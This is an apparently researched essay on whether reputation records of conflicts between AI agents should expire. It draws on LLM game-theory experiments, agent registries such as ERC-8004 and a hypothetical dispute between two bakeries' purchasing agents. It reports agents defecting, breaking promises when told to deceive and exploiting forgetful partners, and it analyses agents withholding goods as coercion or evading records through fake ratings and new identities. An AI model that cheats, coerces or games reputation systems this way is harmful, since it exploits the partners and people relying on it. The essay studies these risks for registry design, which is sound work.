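Agents usually cooperated less with no history than with a long one. In 24 of the 28 combinations, agents that saw no history cooperated less than half the time, and in the trust game none of the models reached 15 percent. A partner who can't see past choices can't reward or punish them, so the agents had no incentive to cooperate. The students behaved similarly when they had no history.

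### Good records and bad ones

In Liu and colleagues' explanation, the agents get into a feud like Ann and Ben's. One agent defects, the other retaliates, and both moves stay in the prompt for as many rounds as the history covers. A longer history collects more defections, which makes it harder for a few cooperative moves to change the overall pattern.

To test whether the content of the history or just its length reduced cooperation, the researchers altered the record in the trust game. The agents still saw 80 rounds, but all except the last few were invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the percentage of cooperative moves the models made with this altered record and with only real rounds.

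| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

A long history did not in itself reduce cooperation. All five models cooperated most when they saw 80 rounds that were nearly all cooperative. The effect weakened as Liu and colleagues included more real rounds in the history. With 40 real rounds out of 80, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation fell to 12 percent.

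Expiry corresponds to the column with two real rounds, where old entries disappear and nothing replaces them. It helped all five models, four of them by a lot, but less than the invented history did. The invented history is closer to the Chinese amnesty, under which the central bank's database lists a late payment as normal. It worked here partly because the partner was a copy of the same model and saw an equally favorable record. An agent with a false record of its partner's good behavior would be easy to exploit if that partner meant to cheat.

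In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried invented histories that mixed cooperation with defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 percent of the time after a purely cooperative history with two real rounds, but 3 percent after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost every time after both. Some models evidently detect the defections and cooperate anyway, since several of those that kept cooperating mentioned past defections very often in their written reasoning.

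The models that stopped cooperating did not sound more vengeful in their reasoning. With a two-round history, GPT-OSS-20B used 36 words about cooperation per thousand words of reasoning. With an 80-round history it used 15, and its use of words about risk and betrayal fell slightly, from 14 to 13. These counts are crude, since the list of cooperative words includes "optimal", which can also describe a plan to defect. But the result fits the examples of written reasoning. In one public goods game with an 80-round history, the model's reasoning in round 500 had shrunk to a copy of the previous round's entry, and it defected again.

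### When only one side forgets

Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that could see two past rounds with one that could see 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more than its partner in all five models they tried. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated in 32 percent of rounds and its partner in 4 percent, so its partner must have cheated it in at least 28 percent of rounds.

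Gemma-3-12B pairs cooperated in 51 percent of moves when both agents had short memories, 28 percent when only one did and 10 percent when neither did. Forgetting by one agent helped the pair somewhat but hurt that agent. An agent that deletes its own log while others keep theirs is in the same position, which is a reason to prefer a rule that binds both sides.

The results from groups of three are less consistent. Liu and colleagues describe distrust as spreading from agents with long memories to the rest. In GPT-OSS-20B groups, cooperation did drop from 47 percent to 28 percent when one of the three agents had a long memory. But Llama-4-Scout groups cooperated more when some agents had long memories and others had short ones (about 90 percent) than when all three had short memories (83 percent) or long memories (46 percent).

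### Thinking aloud and thinking ahead

Long histories usually did less harm to cooperation when agents had to give their move without writing out their reasoning. The biggest change was in the trust game with 80 rounds of history, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7 percent of the time with reasoning and 100 percent without. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents which write out their reasoning list old defections, which makes another one easier to justify.

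Removing the reasoning did not reliably increase cooperation, however. At 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, no different in seven and lower in four. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53 percent to zero when the reasoning was removed. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97 percent with two rounds to 25 percent with 80.

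The content of the agents' reasoning may matter more than whether they reasoned at all. In the combinations that Liu and colleagues call immune, a larger share of the words in the reasoning concerned the future and mutual benefit. To test whether such reasoning causes cooperation, they gave Mistral-7B extra training on 1,751 passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose from 50 to 100 percent in that game, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma and from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma.

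The model's improvement in three games outside its training suggests that it learned something general, though it may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues chose the passages for their style of reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98 percent of the passages that passed their filter ended in cooperation. Testing the retrained model against a partner that always defects would help to settle this, because a model that has learned to think ahead should soon stop cooperating with such a partner.

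A reminder can have a similar effect. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found that several small reasoning models became more likely to reciprocate cooperation when the prompt told them to consider their total payoff across all rounds. Models trained mainly to follow instructions had the opposite problem and were often reluctant to retaliate even when a partner exploited them. Shorter memories would only hide the evidence of exploitation from these models.

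### What the eighty-round result leaves open

The seven models in *The Memory Curse* came out between 2023 and 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of 2026. Newer models seem inclined to cooperate, since *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of models and prompts. But we can't infer from this how they would react to eighty rounds of mixed history. The layout of the history might also matter, so *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the memory format while keeping the game the same.

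A larger limitation is that the same agents played each other throughout, and nobody else would ever see what they did. The experiment therefore could not measure how much strangers lose when a cheat's record disappears, or how much a record that is too short weakens deterrence.

Agents may also give old offences less weight over time, even when the record remains. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, fitted equations to the behavior of Gemini agents in two market games. In these equations, an agent's concern for joint profit drops almost to zero after a rival takes more than its share, but it can recover one round later because it depends only on the rival's latest move. A separate retaliation term shrinks each round, and shrinks further if the rival makes amends. Some of this pattern may come from the instructions, since at least one prompt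 told agents to punish exploitation in the next round.

### Promises and apologies

Agents that can talk can recover from mutual defection without forgetting it. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, agents without special instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 when they were silent and 0.22 when they could send messages. An agent could tell its partner that it would cooperate next, and these agents nearly always kept such promises. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84 percent of theirs. Here too, forgiveness depends on memory, because a record of broken promises would help partners tell honest agents from deceptive ones.

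In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested more capable models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move.

After cheating a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised and almost always cooperated in the next round. The partner they had cheated cooperated 66 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46 percent with Gemini. Whether that is too forgiving depends on the payoffs, which Ufeoshi and colleagues varied. The reasoning that earlier gave a limit of one third implies that a player could safely forgive up to two-thirds of defections in the standard version of their game. In the harshest version it could safely forgive none, because a player gained as much by cheating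 as it lost by being cheated. The published rates combine the versions, so they don't show whether the models adjusted to the payoffs.

When Claude apologised after cheating, it was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate. It cooperated 73 percent of the time after apologising and 41 percent when it had not. Mistral often apologised after being cheated and then defected anyway. These are correlations, since the models chose when to apologise. Some models also offered to take on part of the victim's penalty. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini made such offers after cheating, mutual cooperation followed, but this did not happen with Claude and Mistral.

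A longer history sometimes helped in this experiment. When Mistral agents saw only that one had just cheated the other, all 30 trials ended in mutual defection. When they could also see the round before, 22 percent of trials ended in mutual cooperation, almost always because both agents had cooperated in that earlier round. Deleting all old entries would remove this reason to forgive, while deleting only adverse entries would keep it.

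### Models that know a partner's reputation

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, studied what happens when an agent starts with information from elsewhere. Before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, they told Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known. The partner was a program that played either generously or exploitatively.

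The models responded mainly to what the partner did, cooperating 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. They also responded to reputation, cooperating in 62 percent of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and 42 percent with those who had a bad one. The two groups behaved equally well, because de Melo and colleagues had paired each reputation equally often with each way of playing.

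A partner with a bad reputation therefore lost 20 percentage points on average, even though the reputation gave the model no useful information. An outdated adverse record could harm an agent that has since changed in the same way, and removing it would benefit both sides. But if the reputation had been accurate, removing it would have meant that the models could identify an exploitative partner only after being cheated.

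## Should records of conflict between AI agents expire?

Records of ordinary disputes between AI agents should probably stop affecting how strangers treat an agent after a time, as long as investigators can still read them. Nobody appears to have tested expiry in a working registry of agents, so this answer is an inference from evidence about borrowers, from game theory and from small experiments with language models. The comparison with credit files also fails in important ways, because an agent with a bad record can often return under a new name, and a record of carrying out threats may even help the agent.

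### What registries keep in 2026

An agent's past dealings remain in its own logs, in its partners' logs and sometimes in a public registry. A registry gives each agent a lasting identifier that others can attach ratings to. Ethereum's ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries, and the first one went live on January 29, 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains by May 13. Most of the agents were placeholders, and only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

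The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 keeps old ratings of AI agents and gives them the same weight as new ones in the average its registry calculates. A client can revoke a rating it gave, which removes it from the average but leaves it readable. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund. An early version of the standard set an expiry date on a client's permission to leave a rating, but not on the rating itself. Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version, none of them about the age of entries.

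Other designs do discount the past. Cairn, a rating service by Chard and colleagues, halves the weight of each rating every three days but keeps the full log. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes CRT, a shared memory for teams of agents, in which an agent's trust score moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a knowledge base together, an inactive agent keeps its average score, but the uncertainty around that score grows over time. The table shows what would happen to an agent with a score of 0.2 that received no new ratings for 30 days.

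| System | Score after 30 quiet days |
|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | 0.20 |
| *Deliberative Curation* | 0.20, with less certainty |
| CRT | 0.35 |
| Cairn | 0.50 |

Little evidence supports choosing one speed of forgetting over another. Chard and colleagues tested a single half-life, and *Deliberative Curation* leaves the speed to whoever runs the system.

These systems mainly record how well an agent did its work, not whether it threatened or punished anyone. ERC-8004 lets raters invent their own labels, so someone could label a rating "withheld delivery". But the standard doesn't define such labels, and Xiong and colleagues found raters using the same label with different scales.

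### Two purchasing agents fall out

Suppose two bakeries, Alder and Birch, each leave purchasing to an AI agent. The agents order flour together to get a bulk price. The mill delivers all of it to Alder, whose agent sends Birch its half. Then Alder's agent says that Birch owes $2,000 for the last delivery, and Birch's agent says it has already paid. Alder's agent threatens to withhold the next delivery until the money arrives. Birch's agent refuses to pay, Alder's agent keeps the flour, and Birch closes for two days. Birch then pays, perhaps for the second time, and its agent rates Alder's agent 0 out of 100 for withholding a delivery.

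An outsider who reads that rating can't tell whether Alder's agent collected a debt or extorted $2,000.

If Alder's agent already had four ratings of 100, the permanent entry lowers its ERC-8004 average to 80. Five more ratings of 100 would raise it to 90. A dishonest agent can post those itself from new accounts for about 1.4 cents in total on the cheapest of the three blockchains, by Xiong and colleagues' median figure, but an honest agent has to earn them from customers. The permanent entry therefore does the most harm to honest agents with few customers.

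### Five rules for one entry

Suppose that while the rating counts in full, wary partners demand guarantees that cost Alder $100 a day. If Alder's agent was extorting $2,000, the rating deters it only if it costs Alder as much as 20 days at full weight. A weight that halves every h days adds up, over its whole life, to

h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44h

days at full weight. A half-life of three days therefore costs Alder about $430, which is too little, and a half-life of 30 days costs about $4,330, which is enough. (This ignores discounting, which matters little over a few weeks.)

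The table compares five rules. The judgments are inferences from the credit and game evidence, since no source has compared these rules for agents.

| Rule | Deterrence | Redemption | Lock-in of grudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Strong, up to the cost of taking a new name | Only by outweighing the entry with good ratings | High |
| Fixed window of 90 days | Costs Alder $9,000 | Complete, on a known date | Ends if retaliation stops for 90 days |
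| Fading weight, 30-day half-life | Costs Alder $4,330 | Gradual | Weakens between incidents |
| Expiry on repair of the harm | Depends on the cost of repair and the chance of a record | Fast, for those who can afford it | Ends if someone can certify the repair |
| Hidden from counterparties, kept for auditors | Depends on whether auditors punish | Immediate among strangers | Low among strangers, unchanged between the two agents |

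Neither deleting records after a fixed window nor reducing their weight over time ends a feud that keeps producing new entries. If the two agents take turns withholding something once a month, a 90-day window always contains about three incidents. With a 30-day half-life, the total weight just after each incident settles at twice that of a single new incident. A three-day half-life would clear almost everything between incidents, but it is too short to deter the first one. The solution is to stop counting a justified punishment as a new offence, as in Li and Lukyanov's model. This requires the registry to record what each act was a response to.

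Expiry on repair gives Alder a reason to compensate Birch, but someone has to decide when the harm is repaired. Under ERC-8004 the injured party decides, because only the client who gave a rating can revoke it. If the rating would otherwise cost Alder $9,000, Birch's agent could demand almost that much to revoke it, even if Birch lost only $3,000. Two agents that had both behaved badly could also agree to revoke each other's ratings, which would leave strangers with no warning. A neutral arbiter would avoid both problems.

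Repair may also be too cheap to deter. If only half of such acts lead to a record and repair costs $3,000, Alder's agent pays $1,500 on average for an act that brings in $2,000. The Belgian credit register combined repayment with a waiting period, and a registry of agents could do the same.

Hiding the entry from the start protects Alder's agent from a pile-on by strangers, but its next partner gets no warning. The rule deters only if auditors can fine or suspend the agent. It makes more sense to let strangers see the entry for 90 days and restrict it to auditors afterwards. Researchers could then also check whether 90 days was the right length.

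### The case for expiry

A bad rating may be mistaken. Suppose the bank discovers three weeks later that it had mislaid Birch's first payment. Birch's agent was telling the truth, and Alder's agent acted on the only information it had, but the rating of 0 remains. Deliberately false ratings are also easy to post. Of the ERC-8004 ratings that Xiong and colleagues examined, between 98.7 and 100 percent, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Pooling many ratings helps only while most raters are honest. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, once slanderers made up nearly half of the raters, the system flagged almost every honest agent as bad.

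Expiry removes true entries along with false ones, which is a reason to demand better evidence instead. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task. This would stop most invented ratings, but it wouldn't settle the bakers' dispute, because both sides could prove that they had dealt with each other. Expiry limits the damage from errors that evidence can't resolve.

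Agents can also change overnight if their owner replaces the underlying model, whereas a borrower's riskiness drifts slowly. One developer objected on Ethereum's discussion forum that an agent's ratings don't guarantee the same results once someone else buys it. An outdated record does harm, since the language models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated less with partners who had a bad reputation, even when that reputation carried no information.

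However, an update may not remove the cause of the conflict. If Alder told its agent to withhold goods whenever an invoice looks unpaid, a new model will follow the same instruction. Clearing the record at every update would also encourage owners to make trivial updates. A fixed expiry period is crude, but the registry would not have to decide which updates matter.

A third reason for expiry is that agents can retaliate automatically. They can check a score before every order and refuse anyone below a threshold without a person reviewing the case. In *The Memory Curse*, many language models stopped cooperating when given a long history that included defections.

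A fading weight may not be enough to end such a refusal. In one of Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents dealt only with partners whose score was at least 0.5. Low-rated agents then got no work and so no new ratings, and the system almost stopped detecting liars. A strict threshold of 0.5 may also turn a fading record into a permanent ban, because a bad score that fades towards the neutral 0.5 gets closer every day but never reaches it. The threshold has to be slightly below 0.5, or some agents have to risk dealing with low-rated partners.

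In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) found signs of this kind of lock-in in a simulated orchard. Learning agents picked apples that regrow only if some are left, and they could temporarily knock one another out of play. Agents that tracked one another's reputations collected more than twice as many apples as agents that didn't. The total was highest when every agent shared its opinions with all the others, but the apples were less evenly divided than when opinions stayed private or spread only to neighbours. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with a bad reputation among all the others were knocked out repeatedly and struggled to recover. Sharing only among neighbours kept most of the benefit without this inequality.

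Critics of expiry could answer that the problem is retaliation, and that designers should limit how agents respond to a bad record instead of deleting it. That would work if one body controlled all the agents. In an open market, no single agent gains by overlooking a record, so someone has to enforce expiry.

### The case against expiry

Some harmful acts are rare but serious. If records expired after 90 days, an agent that does serious damage once every two years would have a clean record 88 percent of the time, and its partners would lose the information that mattered most to them.

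A registry could keep records of grave acts visible for longer, as American law allows for bankruptcies. But no retention period protects the first victim, so partners should also limit what they entrust to any agent. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent which turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision may put an unlimited amount at risk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes graduated authority, under which less trusted agents face closer supervision and caps on the value of their transactions.

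Agents can wait for their bad records to expire. Software loses little by waiting, so an owner with four agents could have each one cheat, rest for 90 days and return while the others work. The owner would have a clean agent ready to cheat about every three weeks. Gradually reducing the weight of old records has a similar weakness. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, an agent that had turned bad lost most of its work. Each time the evidence faded, it regained that work, failed another job and got caught again.

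Counting completed deals instead of days would stop agents from simply waiting out their records, but an agent could then clear its record with easy jobs, a form of inflation that *Intelligent AI Delegation* also describes. And an agent that nobody will deal with could never clear its record. In Wu and Silva's simulation, an agent's reputation changed only when others saw it do something new, so an agent that others avoided kept its old reputation however long it waited. A combined rule looks better. The entry would expire after both 90 days and a certain value of honest deals, and partners would offer small, capped deals in the meantime.

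Expiry can also destroy evidence. Suppose Alder's agent withholds deliveries from ten small bakeries over three years, always in a dispute over an invoice. Each case looks like a misunderstanding, and only someone who sees all ten can recognise a deliberate tactic. According to Ethereum, ERC-8004 keeps its entries to preserve the integrity of the audit trail.

Investigators need the evidence, but Alder's next customer doesn't need all of it. A sealed archive would meet the objection if its keeper were trustworthy, though the dispute over SCHUFA's database of expired entries shows how easily people come to doubt the keeper. Keeping a record also doesn't mean that anyone will find it. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's log by describing a task and looking for the tool that an agent had used for it. The right tool appeared among the first five results 34 percent of the time if most of its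 reviews were bad, and 72 percent of the time otherwise.

### A new name instead of a clean record

An agent's owner can give it a new identity by registering it again, which a borrower can't easily do. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can change identity at will. In their model, a large number of players meet random partners and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

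Their result implies a limit on how long an adverse record can matter, although they don't discuss expiry. Suppose new agents get poor terms for their first 60 days. Alder's agent then has no reason to keep its name through a 90-day record, because it can take a new one and face poor terms for only 60 days. Extending the record to a year wouldn't change that. The longer record would be effective only if the market gave every newcomer, including the honest ones, poor terms for a year.

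Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a name is worth more to some agents than to others. In their model, an agent's business depends on its score and on how much evidence supports it. If an agent cheats and keeps its name, its new score is

(1 − λ) × old score + λ × rating for the misconduct

where λ is the weight of the latest feedback. With an old score of 0.9, a λ of 0.1 and a rating of 0, the score falls only to 0.81, and the long track record remains. A new name would reset both. Established agents therefore tend to keep their names and put up with the bad entry, while an agent with a poor score and a short history loses almost nothing by starting again. Long retention periods bind the agents that have the most to lose, and the worst agents escape them.

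A good name can also make cheating more tempting, because partners entrust more to its owner. Suppose an agent handles orders worth v. It can run off with a share θ of that, and by doing so gives up a fee f. If it has to lock up a share κ as a deposit, which it loses if it cheats, its immediate gain from cheating is roughly

(θ − f − κ)v

With $10,000 of orders, a θ of 60 percent and a fee of 5 percent, cheating brings in $5,500 without a deposit and nothing with a 55 percent deposit. These figures leave out the cost of a new identity and the value of the agent's future business. A deposit works even on an agent that plans to change its name, because the agent loses the money before it can switch. But a deposit makes honest work more expensive and, like expiry on repair, requires someone to decide who cheated.

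Friedman and Resnick consider two other remedies. Entry fees make it possible to trust newcomers at once, but they exclude people who would earn too little to cover them. The other is a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace, which standard encryption techniques make possible. For AI agents, the issuer would have to give one to each owner, not each agent, because owners can make as many agents as they like. Once names are hard to replace, retention periods matter again. Expiry does too, because an agent can no longer escape a mistaken entry by starting over.

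### Which version inherits the record?

ERC-8004 attaches an agent's record to its identifier, a token that the owner can sell. The owner can also change the file that describes the agent at any time. A new model or a new owner therefore inherits the old ratings unless someone registers the agent again. ERC-8004 provides what Gatta and colleagues call protocol identity, which is the name in the registry, but not economic identity, which is the party that gains or loses.

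A registry identity doesn't always correspond to a single agent or to whoever runs it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking registries, gives the example of one agent on three blockchains with three names, three scores and no proof on any blockchain that they belong together. Xiong and colleagues report that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Holding the original registrant responsible would mean blaming one account for thousands of agents it doesn't run.

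Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that a national leader's personal reputation matters more when that leader has more influence over policy. This offers a partial guide for AI agents, since it suggests that a record should stay with whatever made the decision. If Alder's instructions led its agent to withhold the flour, the record should stay with Alder even after Alder changes models. If the model misread a payment notice, the record should lose force once a new model reads such notices correctly. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened, so the safer default is that new versions inherit the record and owners can apply for early removal if they show that they have fixed the cause.

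CRT keeps a separate trust score for each field, so an agent starts at a neutral 0.5 when it first works in a new one. This makes sense for skill, because an agent that codes well may know nothing about medicine, but less sense for conflict, because an agent that withholds flour to win an argument might also withhold medical supplies.

### Private logs survive

When a registry deletes an entry, Birch's agent still has its own log of the dispute. Lenders can remember old defaults too, but agents can copy and exchange logs almost effortlessly. The European court's rule that a bureau must delete its copy of an expired public record works because bureaus are few and regulators know where to find them, but nobody could check the memory of every purchasing agent.

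Public expiry therefore helps Alder's agent with strangers more than with Birch. The two agents can continue the feud using their private logs, and if only one of them forgets, the other may exploit the one that forgot. Outdated copies can also mislead strangers. Chard and colleagues warn that an agent that saves a Cairn score and doesn't look it up again won't notice that the score has faded.

One draft Ethereum standard suggests a way to limit the effects of a conflict record without deleting it. An agent can record that it refuses to rely on another agent, and this refusal overrides everyone else's endorsements, but only in the refusing agent's own decisions. Birch's agent could then refuse to deal with Alder's agent indefinitely without turning the rest of the market against Alder's agent.

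### When a record of aggression pays

A default damages a borrower's standing with other lenders, but carrying out a threat may help an agent's reputation as well as hurt it. After the flour dispute, some of Alder's partners will avoid its agent, while others may start to pay disputed invoices at once because they now believe its threats.

Political scientists say a country has a reputation for resolve when others expect it to risk a fight to get its way. Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that such a reputation deters attacks. Argentina's leaders, for example, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 after concluding from Britain's retreats elsewhere that Britain would not fight for the islands.

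A bad record may benefit an AI agent, though this is an inference. Suppose frightened partners concede $130 a day to Alder, while the caution of others costs it $100 a day. The record then earns Alder $30 a day. If the record is permanent, it earns almost $11,000 a year on top of the original $2,000, so keeping it longer encourages threats instead of deterring them. Expiry after 90 days caps the record's earnings at $2,700, so it can discourage aggression when a bad record is profitable.

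The drawback is that expiry also weakens legitimate threats. If Birch really hadn't paid, Alder's threat to withhold goods was legitimate, and such threats give its partners a reason to pay. A registry could reduce this problem by recording whether an arbiter found the threat justified.

*Reputation, History, and War* (Crescenzi, Kathman and Long, 2007) questions whether a violent reputation keeps the peace. The researchers studied pairs of countries from 1817 to 2000 and found that war was more likely if the two had fought each other before, or if either had a reputation for conflict with others. They argue that leaders who expect a confrontation distrust the other side's promises and choose coercion, and that this effect outweighs the benefit of having learned about the other side's strength. An unresolved quarrel, such as a disputed border, could also cause both the old conflicts and the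 new war. Daryl Press and others argue that leaders in a crisis look at present power and interests and largely ignore the past.

Observers also learn different things from the same dispute. *Reputation and Interstate Conflict* (Crescenzi, 2007) models countries as learning from disputes they took no part in, with most weight on cases like their own. North Korea would therefore learn more from how the United States treats Iraq than from how it treats Canada. If agents reason similarly, small bakeries that depend on Alder would take Birch's experience as a warning and give in, while a supermarket chain would ignore it or buy elsewhere. The record would then help Alder most against its weakest partners.

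Whether language models would give in is unknown. The models in de Melo and colleagues' experiment cooperated less with partners who had a competitive reputation, which looks more like avoidance than submission. But they were playing a prisoner's dilemma, which gives players no way to avert a threat by making a concession.

Research on war also suggests a different way for records to fade. Crescenzi and colleagues use a score for each pair of countries that runs from −1 for extreme conflict to 1 for extreme cooperation. In a year without new events, the score shrinks towards zero:

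new score = old score × e^(−αd/(h + 1))

Here d is the time since the last event, h is the number of past events between the pair, and α sets the overall speed of fading. The score fades faster as the time without an event grows, and more slowly for pairs with more past events. With an α of 0.1, chosen for illustration, a pair with one past event keeps 6 percent of its score after ten years without another, while a pair with nine keeps 58 percent.

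Cairn and CRT fade every agent's record at the same speed. A registry that copied the countries' formula would let a first dispute fade quickly and a pattern of disputes fade slowly. Alder's agent would then get a second chance, but not a new one every 90 days. But the formula describes relations between countries, and nobody designed it to improve them. The registry would also have to count breaches per deal, not in total. Otherwise a busy honest agent, which will collect many mistaken entries, would take longer and longer to recover from each one.
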